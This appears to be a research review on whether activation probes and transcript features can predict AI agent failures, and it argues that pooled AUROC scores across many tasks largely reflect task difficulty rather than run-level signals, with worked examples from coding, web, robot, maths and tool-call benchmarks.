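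A long record of actions contains more information than those five features. A web agent might click the same dead link five times and give the click a high probability each time, so that the loop shows up in the action history but not in the token probabilities. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a predictor based on token confidence with one that uses 31 features of the visible record, including repeated actions, loops and execution errors. Neither is an activation probe. For GPT-5.4 nano on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of simulated websites, the action history had an AUROC of 0.755 and token confidence 0.627. For GPT-5.2, token confidence did better, with 0.722 against 0.676. Each method did better in four of the eight pairings of model and benchmark that allowed the comparison, so the action history is not reliably the better signal.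 Pan and colleagues split the data by task and had only one run per model and task, so they could not compare repeated attempts. Their label changes from "on track" to "failing" at the first serious error that the agent never corrects, so their AUROC also compares early and late steps of the same failed run.

### Closer to the failure

In *Goal-Drift Probes*, linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B predicted failure on ALFWorld three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989. This was far higher than the score of a predictor based on behaviour, and higher than the scores of controls with random projections and shuffled labels. The same kind of probe on Llama-3-8B scored between 0.97 and 0.98.

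Part of the gap to Ruan and colleagues' 0.815 probably comes from when the probes are read. Ruan and colleagues count rounds from the start of the episode, whereas "three steps in advance" is counted back from the failure, whose timing is unknown while the episode is running. An ALFWorld episode ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of steps, so failed episodes tend to be long, and a reading near the end of one comes late. A probe could then score well by detecting how many steps have passed.

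The study controlled for this by linearly removing the step number from the activations. The AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, so a plain step counter is an unlikely explanation. Nonlinear traces of the step number could remain, as could anything else that builds up over a long episode, such as a record of failed actions. Failed actions would be a legitimate warning sign, but they are also visible in the transcript.

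The probe's mean AUROC was 0.99 when it had to predict failures on types of task that were missing from its training data. AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.91 on two new collections of episodes with different random seeds, and to between 0.88 and 0.90 on a separate ALFWorld split. These lower figures are the better guide to how a monitor would perform on fresh episodes. It is odd that they are lower, since one would expect a new type of task to be a bigger change than a new random seed. One possible cause is that the original training and test data shared something that the new collections did not, such as attempts at the same tasks. The abstract does not describe how the study split repeated attempts between training and test data, and it gives no score for telling failed attempts from successful ones at the same task.

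The study also found that the probe directions for different kinds of failure were similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.79. This is consistent with a general "about to fail" signal, but also with a general sign of a hard task, especially since a probe on the same activations could identify the agent's task with 83.4% balanced accuracy.

All these labels come from how the episode actually ended, so a good position counts as failing if the agent blunders later. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, avoid this by sampling N complete continuations from each step t and averaging their rewards:

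r_t = (1/N) · Σ rᵢ, where rᵢ is the final reward of continuation i.

A high r_t means that the agent usually succeeds from this point, whatever happened in the original run. Kaur and colleagues then label a step as a success if its average reward is typical of successful steps but not of failing ones, and as a failure in the opposite case. Steps that fit both groups, or neither, get no label. Excluding them makes prediction easier than in real monitoring, where the probe would have to score these steps too.

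The agent was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on demonstrations. Each step number had its own probe, so a probe couldn't succeed by telling early steps from late ones. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the probes classified 83% to 100% of steps correctly on familiar tasks and 50% to 100% on new ones. In ALFWorld the range was 60% to 95%. These results compare runs of different tasks at the same step number, with no separate result for repeated attempts at one task.

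The test sets must have been very small. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as 20 test cases would produce, and several ScienceWorld figures match sets of 11 or 12 cases. An accuracy of 75% on 20 cases is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The results therefore support the idea that activations differ between promising and unpromising states, but they are too imprecise to show how this difference develops from step to step.

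### Whether the code will pass its tests

Researchers can check the state of a coding agent's work during an episode by running the tests after every edit. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) did this in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. They gave two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified and the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench-Pro, all taken from real software projects. The models made up to ten attempts per task, producing 22,714 runs and 79,480 edits.

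After each edit, Silva and colleagues checked whether the program parses or compiles, whether it passes all the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it breaks a test that used to pass. They used each result to label every token the agent writes until its next edit. A linear probe predicted whether the current code passed all tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna, while probes with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.50. The AUROC for predicting whether the code parses stayed below 0.60 on SWE-Bench-Verified, where over 92% of the labels are positive. It reached 0.78 on SWE-Bench-Pro, which has more programming languages and many more syntax failures.

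For the forecasts, Silva and colleagues trained a separate probe for each distance k, which reads the activation at one step and predicts the label k steps later. These are approximate scores for Laguna and the label "passes all tests":

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues report that such forecasts beat chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead. They call this distance the agent's "latent programming horizon" and interpret it as evidence that the agent represents programs it has not yet written.

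These scores can be explained without assuming that the probe detects a plan for future edits. A label changes only when the agent edits the code, and Laguna's median run on SWE-Bench-Verified has 55 steps and two edits, so a forecast five steps ahead will often be about the current version of the code. At longer distances, the score on SWE-Bench-Pro falls only from 0.65 at 25 steps to 0.60 at 50. If the probe were detecting a plan for a particular edit, we would expect the score to fall more as the edit gets further away. The nearly constant score more likely reflects information about the whole task, such as how hard it is.

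The scores for the current code have a similar weakness. Each task starts from a program that fails some of the tests, so every token before the first edit has the label "does not pass". A probe can do better than chance by recognising that the agent hasn't changed anything yet. Shuffling all the labels doesn't control for this, because it also breaks the link between the label and the stage of the run. Shuffling them only among tokens from the same stage would be a fairer test, as in the patching experiments on chains of reasoning, where the controls kept position fixed.

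Silva and colleagues kept all attempts at a task in the same part of the split. Their AUROC pools tokens across tasks, attempts and stages of the same attempt, and they report no score within tasks. The probe forecasts the code's state at a given step, which is the same as the episode's outcome only at the final version.

### Unfamiliar tasks and robots

Grouping the data by task tests a probe on new tasks of a familiar kind. Silva and colleagues went further and applied probes trained on one coding benchmark to the other, without retraining. The probes for full and partial correctness scored between 0.63 and 0.78, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on the benchmark they were trained on. The loss is moderate, but both benchmarks involve repairing existing software with the same agent program.

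Failure detectors for robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, can lose much more performance on unfamiliar tasks. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these detectors in simulation. One of them, SAFE-MLP, is a small neural network that reads the policy's internal features. Using the first quarter of each episode, it had an AUROC of 0.773 for the policy π0 on new attempts at its training tasks and 0.589 on tasks it had never seen. It fell from 0.809 to 0.679 for OpenVLA and from 0.742 to 0.615 for GR00T, but only from 0.737 to 0.710 for π0.5. These drops show how much a detector's performance can depend on familiar tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that internal features combine the look of the scene with the robot's behaviour, and that a small detector overfits to the scene. They have an interest in this result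 because their own detector uses the robot's movement commands, the elapsed time and the task description. It scored between 0.714 and 0.763 on unseen tasks. On a real robot, it was right in 11 of 24 trials and SAFE-MLP in 5, which is poor for both. Internal features can also help indirectly. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes to read the direction of π0.5's next movement and found that the probes' confidence was the strongest sign of failure among the signals they tried.

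## Telling a failing run from a hard task

A probe that ranks failures above successes across many tasks may be detecting runs that have gone wrong or tasks that are hard. The high scores for predicting failure from activations fit both explanations, because nearly all of them come from comparing a failure on one task with a success on another. Separating the two explanations requires several attempts by the same model at the same task, some failed and some successful.

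Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed collections of such repeated attempts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a run fails depends on the task as well as on what happens during the run.
2. Pooled AUROC compares failures with successes, and in a collection with many tasks almost every comparison is between runs of different tasks.
3. A predictor that knows only how often each task fails can therefore reach a high pooled AUROC.
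4. Such a predictor gives every attempt at a task the same score, so a high pooled AUROC doesn't show that a predictor can tell which attempts will fail.
5. When early predictors have to rank attempts at the same task, they do little better than guessing.

The conclusion about pooled scores follows from how AUROC works, so it holds for any collection with many tasks. The finding that early predictors are weak is experimental, and results from other agents and tasks could contradict it.

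### Two Django tasks

The example that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use comes from SWE-bench Verified and involves two repairs to Django, a framework for building websites. One agent tried each task ten times. It solved task 10914 nine times and task 10973 once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives each one its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for every attempt at 10914 and 0.9 for every attempt at 10973. The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs:

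| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10973 | 10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| 10914 | 10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 10914 | 10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| 10973 | 10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Attempts at the same task always tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, this predictor would stop all ten attempts at 10973, including the one that succeeds, and miss the one failure on 10914.

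### How little same-task pairs count

Let F be the total number of failures and S the total number of successes, and let Fᵤ and Sᵤ be the numbers for task u. There are F · S pairs in all, and Fᵤ · Sᵤ of them lie within task u. The share of pairs that come from the same task is therefore

w = Σ Fᵤ · Sᵤ / (F · S).

Splitting the pairs into same-task and cross-task pairs turns AUROC into a weighted average:

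A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross.

A_within is the average of the individual tasks' AUROCs, weighted by each task's number of pairs. Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves have no within-task pairs, so they don't affect this average. In the Django example, w is 18/100, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82, so A_pool = 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90.

The share of same-task pairs, w, is 1/n when there are n equally hard tasks with the same number of attempts at each, and it is smaller when the tasks differ in difficulty. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, same-task pairs make up almost a fifth of the total when there are only two tasks. If a collection includes several models, a same-task pair must also come from the same model.

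| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Share of model-task combinations with both outcomes | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 3 | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.00025 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 1 | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.000034 |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks) | 17 | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.000088 |
| Latent Programming Horizons, Laguna-XS.2 (coding) | 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.00068 |
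| Latent Programming Horizons, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (coding) | 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% | at most 0.00068 |

At w = 0.00068, improving a predictor from guessing to perfect ranking within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.00034 if its cross-task ranking stayed the same. In practice, a good run-level predictor would also rank cross-task pairs better. But we can't tell from the pooled score whether a high A_cross comes from information about runs or about tasks.

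The share of tasks with mixed outcomes in the table depends partly on how often the agent tried each task. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, three attempts have a 27% chance of including both a success and a failure, and ten attempts have a 65% chance. An agent that solves a task in all three attempts may therefore still fail it sometimes.

### Predictors that never see the run

To test how well task difficulty alone predicts failure, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by the same model's failure rate on that task. On the SWE-agent collection, this baseline had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. A predictor that read the first five turns of the transcript had a pooled AUROC of 0.686 and a within-task AUROC of 0.543. The baseline is therefore far ahead on pooled AUROC, even though it uses no information from the run itself.

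The baseline's pooled and within-task scores are calculated slightly differently. For the pooled score, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues leave each run out of the failure rate used to predict it, so that its own outcome can't affect the prediction. Within a task, this would create an artefact by giving failed runs a lower score than successful ones, so they use the plain failure rate instead. On Django task 10973, for example, the other attempts failed eight times out of nine for each failed run and nine times out of nine for the successful run.

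The baseline needs the results of earlier attempts, which a monitor doesn't have for a new task. Its score of 0.945 shows how much difficulty could explain in principle, but a probe applied to a new task has to estimate difficulty from its input. A simple predictor of this kind, based on the words of the task description and the name of the software project, scored only 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench.

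EarlyEval, a released tool for predicting the outcomes of agent runs, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500, no better than chance. On LiveClawBench, the difficulty ratings and subject areas that the benchmark's creators assigned predicted outcomes with an AUROC of 0.826. The model's identity gave an AUROC of only 0.568, which suggests that differences between tasks affect outcomes more on that benchmark than differences between models.

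Once a task's failure rate was known, information about the current run added little. On LiveClawBench, the failure rate from a task's other runs scored 0.894, the full transcript 0.726, and both together 0.923. Failure rates also predicted failure outside programming. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of tool use in areas such as retail and telecoms, the failure rate from just three other attempts at the same task gave a median pooled AUROC of 0.855.

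### Activations from the first ten turns

Activations might contain signs of failure that don't appear in a transcript. Testing this requires the acting model's weights and the exact text it processed. Silva and colleagues recorded coding runs that provide both. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the runs in which Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each tried 500 tasks ten times.

They fed the recorded tokens back through the model up to the end of turn 1, 3, 5 or 10. At each point, they took the activations from layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 at the last token the agent had written. They trained a linear probe to predict the run's outcome from these activations. They split the data by task and chose the penalty on large weights using only training data.

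The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for multiple tests, none of the Laguna probes beat chance. One Qwen probe did, with an AUROC of 0.551, but this figure is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of many results.

A bug in the pipeline could also produce scores near 0.5, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked for one. The probe scored 1.000 when they gave it a feature that encoded the outcome, and near chance when they gave it random noise or shuffled the labels. Linear probes on the same activations recovered the length of the run so far almost perfectly (R² up to 0.98) and identified the software project with an AUROC of up to 1.00. These results make a bug unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the probe would have found a faint signal, since a feature that encodes the outcome outright is much easier to find.

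The size of the sample gives a better idea of what the test could have missed. The Laguna test had 142 tasks with both outcomes, and the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. The smallest effect that such a test would detect in 80% of repetitions is

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 ≈ 0.554.

The test would almost certainly have detected a true value of 0.60 but could easily have missed one of 0.53. These limits apply to linear probes on the runs tested. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, whereas Silva and colleagues report a median length of 36,000 tokens for their whole collection. The Laguna result therefore comes from relatively short runs, and failures typical of long ones may be underrepresented.

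Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also compared the probe with a predictor that used only the current token's position, the logarithm of that position and the number of turns so far. On Laguna's runs, this length baseline beat the best activation probe in pooled AUROC by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. But its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, which is close to chance. Runs compared at the same turn have the same number of turns, so the baseline must distinguish them by how much text has accumulated. That may reflect the length of the bug report or the amount of code the agent has to read, which depend more on the task than on the attempt.

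The probe scored lower than the length baseline. The activations encode the length of the text almost perfectly, so a well-fitted probe should have matched that baseline. The gap suggests that fitting 2,048 weights to a limited number of runs lost some usable information. The probe could have missed a weak signal of run-level failure for the same reason.

### Checkpoints that reveal the ending

An early prediction can use information from the future if the researcher defines "early" as a fraction of the finished run. A predictor tested at 25% of each run's length gets three turns of a 12-turn run and ten turns of a 40-turn run, so the final length is always four times the number of turns it gets. If failed runs tend to be longer, that alone predicts failure. The predictor wouldn't have this information in live use, because nobody knows when a quarter of a run is over until the run ends.

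Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found this leak in *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), which models an agent's behaviour as movement between a small number of states. Their reimplementation scored 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. It scored 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that included a similar amount of the run. The final length of the run alone scored 0.614, so most of the fractional checkpoint's apparent advantage probably came from the leak.

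Using a fixed turn number avoids the leak. Short runs still drop out at later turns, which can change the score, but comparing the same set of runs at every checkpoint removes that effect.

### The same test on mathematical reasoning

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) derived the same decomposition for language models that reason through mathematics problems. Among 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at a problem predicted whether a solution was correct with a pooled AUROC of 0.873. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the predictor usually just recorded whether that attempt had succeeded.

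Bulut then rebuilt a probe from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) that had predicted, after four tokens, whether a solution would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. The rebuilt probe used public data in which a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. It scored 0.849 on a pooled sample. To compare attempts at the same problem, Bulut used the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, which contained 94% of all failures. In these comparisons, the same probe scored 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527.

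A third version tests whether the probe had simply learned the wrong thing. When a probe trains on attempts at many problems, differences in difficulty explain much of the outcome, so the fitting procedure may ignore a smaller difference between attempts. Bulut therefore subtracted the average activation of each problem from all its attempts:

h′ᵤⱼ = hᵤⱼ − h̄ᵤ,

where hᵤⱼ is the activation for attempt j at problem u and h̄ᵤ is the average over all attempts at u. This removes any constant offset that marks the problem as easy or hard. A new probe, trained on the centred activations and tested on other problems, can only use differences between attempts. These are the scores for the three versions:

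| Tokens generated | Pooled | Same probe, within problems | Centred probe, within problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

The pooled score falls quickly as the model writes more. Bulut attributes the fall to information about the question, which is still present in the first few activations but fades as the solution proceeds. This would also explain why we can infer so little about an attempt from a high score after four tokens, since two attempts can hardly differ in so few tokens.

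The centred probe detected some run-level information at 32 tokens, where it scored 0.556 (95% interval 0.522 to 0.588). Its later scores are hard to distinguish from chance, because average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.54 when Bulut shuffled the labels within problems. The 0.556 is the highest of ten scores, and the centring was a check made after the main results were known. The signal at 32 tokens is small, but it is a reason to look further.

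A few problems had a clear signal that doesn't show in the averages. Bulut fitted a separate probe to each of the 22 problems, and three had scores between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. On two of these three, the failed solutions were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the correct ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning first. The three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. There was no such difference in the probe results for the problems that the model usually got wrong.

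The within-problem test covers only one model and only mathematics. Bulut also recovered the activations by running the solutions through a compressed version of the model, whose most likely next token matched the recorded one 90.6% of the time. That loss of precision could hide a subtle signal, although the probe still reproduced the pooled result.

### Later turns and weaker models

Signs of failure in the transcript become clearer as a run goes on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC of a predictor based on visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The set of runs stayed the same, so the increase can't be due to short runs dropping out. In a separate analysis of every run still going at turn 20, this AUROC was 0.653.

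Training a predictor directly to rank attempts at the same task helped only a little. It scored 0.526 after one turn, 0.535 after three and 0.547 after five. For predictions from visible behaviour, training on pooled labels therefore explains at most a small part of the weak early performance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not train their activation probes to rank attempts at the same task.

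Failing runs also seem harder to tell from successful ones when the acting model is stronger. After ten turns on SWE-agent, the within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.569 for the one with 405 billion. On SWE-rebench, where the agent was the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from turn two to turn twenty. Perhaps a weak agent often fails in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that has already failed, whereas a strong agent's failed runs look much like its successful ones.

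Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.66. The weakest model scored 0.832 and the two strongest scored 0.444 and 0.490. Each score is based on about 29 tasks with mixed outcomes, usually with three runs per task, so chance alone would often move it by up to 0.15 in either direction. The trend is better supported than any single score, but the models differ in more than capability, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the trend as an association.

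### What better probes might find

The activation probes in these tests were simple. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear, single-token probes on pooled labels. A nonlinear probe, or one that combined several tokens, might do better.

There is little evidence so far that nonlinear probes would work better than linear ones. Ruan and colleagues compared their linear probe with a small neural network on the same activations from a crafting game. At a success recall of 97%, early stopping saved 16.7% of generated tokens with the linear probe and 17.2% with the network, a difference well within the noise. But they made this comparison across tasks, so it doesn't rule out a nonlinear signal that separates attempts at the same task.

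Which tokens a probe reads, and when, may matter more. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly filling in and revising a partly hidden text. They averaged activations over the response tokens and compared passing and failing programs for the same problem. With simple linear probes, the best within-problem scores for six diffusion models ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. In a follow-up with centred activations, the score was 0.842 for DiffuCoder-7B and 0.677 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token after another like most language models.

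So a linear probe can separate good attempts from bad ones without relying on task difficulty. But the programs in the follow-up were already complete, which makes this closer to recognising an error than to forecasting a failure. It is also unclear whether the averaging or the later reading caused the different result.

Activations may not have been necessary. The better of two confidence measures scored 0.838 for DiffuCoder, and the log-probability of the completed program scored 0.703 for Qwen2.5-Coder, slightly more than the probe. The DiffuCoder comparison used 95 programs for 19 problems. Miglani and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best layer, so the probe's scores are probably a little too high. They do not claim statistical significance.

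### What repeated attempts could settle

The within-task results don't refute the high scores of Ruan and colleagues. Their pooled AUROCs may be correct as measures of ranking across tasks. The researchers also directly measured the tokens saved, and that result doesn't depend on knowing what information the probe used. But the probe's ability to tell a failing attempt from a successful attempt at the same task remains untested.

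Ruan and colleagues' setup gives reasons to expect a better result than the one for coding agents. It uses small models, and failure seems easier to predict for weaker models. Its episodes are also much shorter, so round three comes almost a third of the way through even the longest WebShop episode.

The steep rise in the WebShop score for Qwen3-1.7B between rounds one and three also suggests that the probe detects more than a hard task, because the task doesn't change. Something that happened in those rounds must have helped the probe, unless the difference comes from episodes that ended in the meantime. But the new information could still be about difficulty. If few items in the shop fit the request, the first search will show this in every attempt, whether or not the agent makes a mistake.

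Ruan and colleagues made four or eight attempts at every task, so they could decide the question without new runs or new probes. For each model and round, they could take all pairs of a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, both still running at that round, and count how often the failed attempt has the higher score.

The test would be sensitive enough to detect a useful signal. If half the TextCraft tasks had four failures and four successes each, the smallest effect detectable with the 80% criterion would be about 0.59. It would be about the same for WebShop if half the tasks had two failures and two successes each. Uneven outcomes or episodes that end early would make the test less sensitive.

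A within-task AUROC near 0.9 in round three would show that the probe detects failing runs. A score near 0.5 would mean that its pooled score comes mostly from differences between tasks. Training a second probe on centred activations would then be worthwhile before concluding that the activations contain no information about the run. The length baseline should get the same comparison, since a long transcript may be a visible sign that a run is failing.

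The probes of Silva and colleagues predict the state of the code at a given moment, so they call for a different comparison. One could test whether they track that state by comparing different attempts at the same task after the same number of edits, which would hold difficulty and the stage of the work roughly constant. The weak result of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues on the same collection is compatible with the finding of Silva and colleagues, because it concerns the final outcome and covers only the first ten turns.

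The probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues use activations from before the answer begins, so they make the same prediction for every run of a task, and their within-task score is necessarily 0.5. This doesn't count against using them to choose a model for each question.

When researchers recorded only one attempt per task, as in David's original study and Pan and colleagues' study of web agents, re-analysis cannot show whether a probe detected a failing run or a hard task. Both studies would need new runs, or at least a comparison with the best available prediction from the task alone. Bulut expects within-problem tests to also reduce the published advantage of probes on intermediate answers, including the probes in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, but presents this as a prediction that such tests could disprove.

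## Predicting or locating an individual wrong action

Even if a probe could tell failing runs from hard tasks, it would not show which action to block. Most actions in a failing run may be correct, and a successful run may contain mistakes that the agent later corrected. To warn about a particular action, a probe has to score wrong actions higher than correct ones in the same run. A high AUROC for classifying whole runs doesn't guarantee this, and neither does a high AUROC over steps pooled from many runs.

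### What a difficulty detector scores on single steps

Imagine 100 hard and 100 easy episodes of 20 steps each. Each step goes wrong with a probability of 10% in a hard episode and 1% in an easy one, independently of the other steps. The agent always carries out all 20 steps, and the episode fails if any step is wrong. The probability of failure is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88 for a hard episode and 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18 for an easy one.

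On average, the collection then contains:

| | Hard episodes | Easy episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes | 88 | 18 |
| Successful episodes | 12 | 82 |
| Wrong steps | 200 | 20 |
| Correct steps | 1,800 | 1,980 |

Suppose a probe has learned only to recognise hard episodes. It gives every step of a hard episode a score of 1 and every other step a score of 0. With two possible scores and ties counting as half,

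AUROC = ½ + ½ · (share of failures scored 1 − share of successes scored 1).

For whole episodes, the AUROC is ½ + ½ · (88/106 − 12/94) ≈ 0.85. For steps pooled across episodes, it is ½ + ½ · (200/220 − 1,800/3,780) ≈ 0.72. Within any one episode, all steps have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50. Flagging every step scored 1 would catch 91% of the wrong steps, but 90% of the flagged steps would contain no error.

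A real agent's errors are not independent, but the same problem arises whenever some tasks produce more errors than others. Comparing steps from the same episode removes differences between tasks but not between kinds of step, so a probe could still score well by detecting, say, that the agent is about to submit its final answer. The strictest test is to sample several actions from the same point and compare the right ones with the wrong ones. A probe that reads the activation before the action can't pass this test because, as in the school-trip example, it gives all the sampled actions the same score. A probe can pass if it reads the finished action instead, and its score can still be used to stop the action if the software waits for the score before executing it.

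### Reading a finished tool call

Tool calls are among the easiest actions to label. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as a bank transfer with a recipient and an amount, so a program can compare it with a reference answer.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran 18 models on 750 requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that tests whether a model turns a request into the right call. A checker sorted the wrong calls into six types:

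- output that a program can't parse
- an argument of the wrong data type
- an invented tool or parameter name
- a call when no tool was needed
- a missing parameter
- a plausible but wrong value

Ordinary software can catch several of these errors. A wrong value is harder to detect, because a call that transfers $500 instead of $50 is still valid.

Yeats and colleagues trained a linear probe at every fifth layer on the activation at the last token of each finished call. They left four models out of the main analysis because they made too many errors. For most of the other 14, the AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. It peaked in the middle to late layers and was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with around 8 billion. The test sets were small. One for Qwen3-8B would contain about 25 wrong calls, so chance alone could shift a single score by about 0.1 in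 either direction.

The programming language of the request explains part of these scores. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Requests | Number | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|
| Python, one tool available | 400 | 16 |
| Python, several tools available | 200 | 9 |
| Java | 100 | 40 |
| JavaScript | 50 | 19 |

A predictor based only on whether a request was in Python would have an AUROC of 0.78. For the other models in the main analysis, it would score 0.68 to 0.79. A probe can almost certainly detect the language easily from an activation, so a pooled score just above 0.80 may reflect little information about the call itself. The advantage of the large models is probably real, since the language-only predictor's AUROC is only about 0.02 higher for them on average.

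The best evidence that the probes detect more than the language comes from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the excluded models. It got only 53% of its calls right, and its errors were spread evenly enough over the languages that knowing the language would not have helped predict them. In a side experiment, its probes scored between 0.90 and 0.95. But 79% of its errors were wrong data types, which a simple check against the tool's specification could catch. The result shows that activations can contain information about the call, but mainly for a type of error that can be caught without a probe.

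Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on three types of error and tested them on the other three. The probes scored above 0.75 for many models, which the researchers take as a sign of a general representation of incorrectness. A probe that had learned to recognise Java and JavaScript would also transfer if both groups of errors were concentrated in those languages. Scoring each language separately would show how much of the transfer remains once language is accounted for.

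A monitor would also need a threshold that catches most wrong calls without flagging too many correct ones. At a threshold that caught 90% of wrong calls, the probes flagged on average about 34% of correct calls for the 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% for the smaller ones. If one call in ten is wrong, only about 23% of the alarms on a 70-billion-parameter model would point to wrong calls. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second check that takes little compute, but not if it interrupts a person.

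Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, tested a small neural network on the last layer's activations over the tokens of the call. Their agents handled calculations in areas such as health, personal finance and shopping. A call counted as wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the reference. These are the results:

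| Model | Share of calls that were wrong | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of always answering "correct" | Wrong calls found | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% |

The probe is useful for GPT-OSS, where about half of the wrong calls are flagged and six out of seven flagged calls are in fact wrong. For Qwen, never flagging a call would be more accurate than using the probe. All three results may be too optimistic because the scores may include training examples. The method sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, but the case counts for GPT-OSS and Llama add up to the full 2,411 calls.

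Resampling, which means requesting the same call from the model three times and checking whether the answers agree, had an accuracy of 94% to 95%, with almost no false alarms. Healy and colleagues claim better recall for the probe, but the figures they cite average over correct and wrong calls. Counting only wrong calls, the probe found 53% for GPT-OSS against 79% for resampling, and 61% against 73% for Llama. The probe found more only for Qwen, with 62% against 45%. The comparison is imprecise because the published figures for resampling imply a different share of wrong calls in two of the three models. The main argument for the probe is therefore that it needs less computation, since it reuses activations the model has already computed.

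### Reading the model before it acts

A probe that runs before the agent writes a tool call has less information, but it can address an error that leaves no call to inspect: failing to use a needed tool. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to predict whether the next step of a task required a tool. They averaged activations over the last 32 tokens before the step and converted them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The probes were right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, where guessing would give about 50%. Probes on the unconverted activations did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because a person can inspect them.

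The label describes what the task required, so a monitor can find mistakes only by comparing the probe's answer with what the model does. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 343 (34.2%) of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about 258 of these omissions before they happened. It also raised false alerts at 23% of the steps where no tool was needed. If that rate also holds for the steps at which GPT-OSS correctly made no call, the 258 correct warnings would come with roughly 200 false ones.

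On a second benchmark, the Berkeley leaderboard, the probes agreed with the reference answer at 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, without retraining. But the published error rates imply that about 88% of those steps required a tool, so a probe that always answered "tool needed" would have done as well or better.

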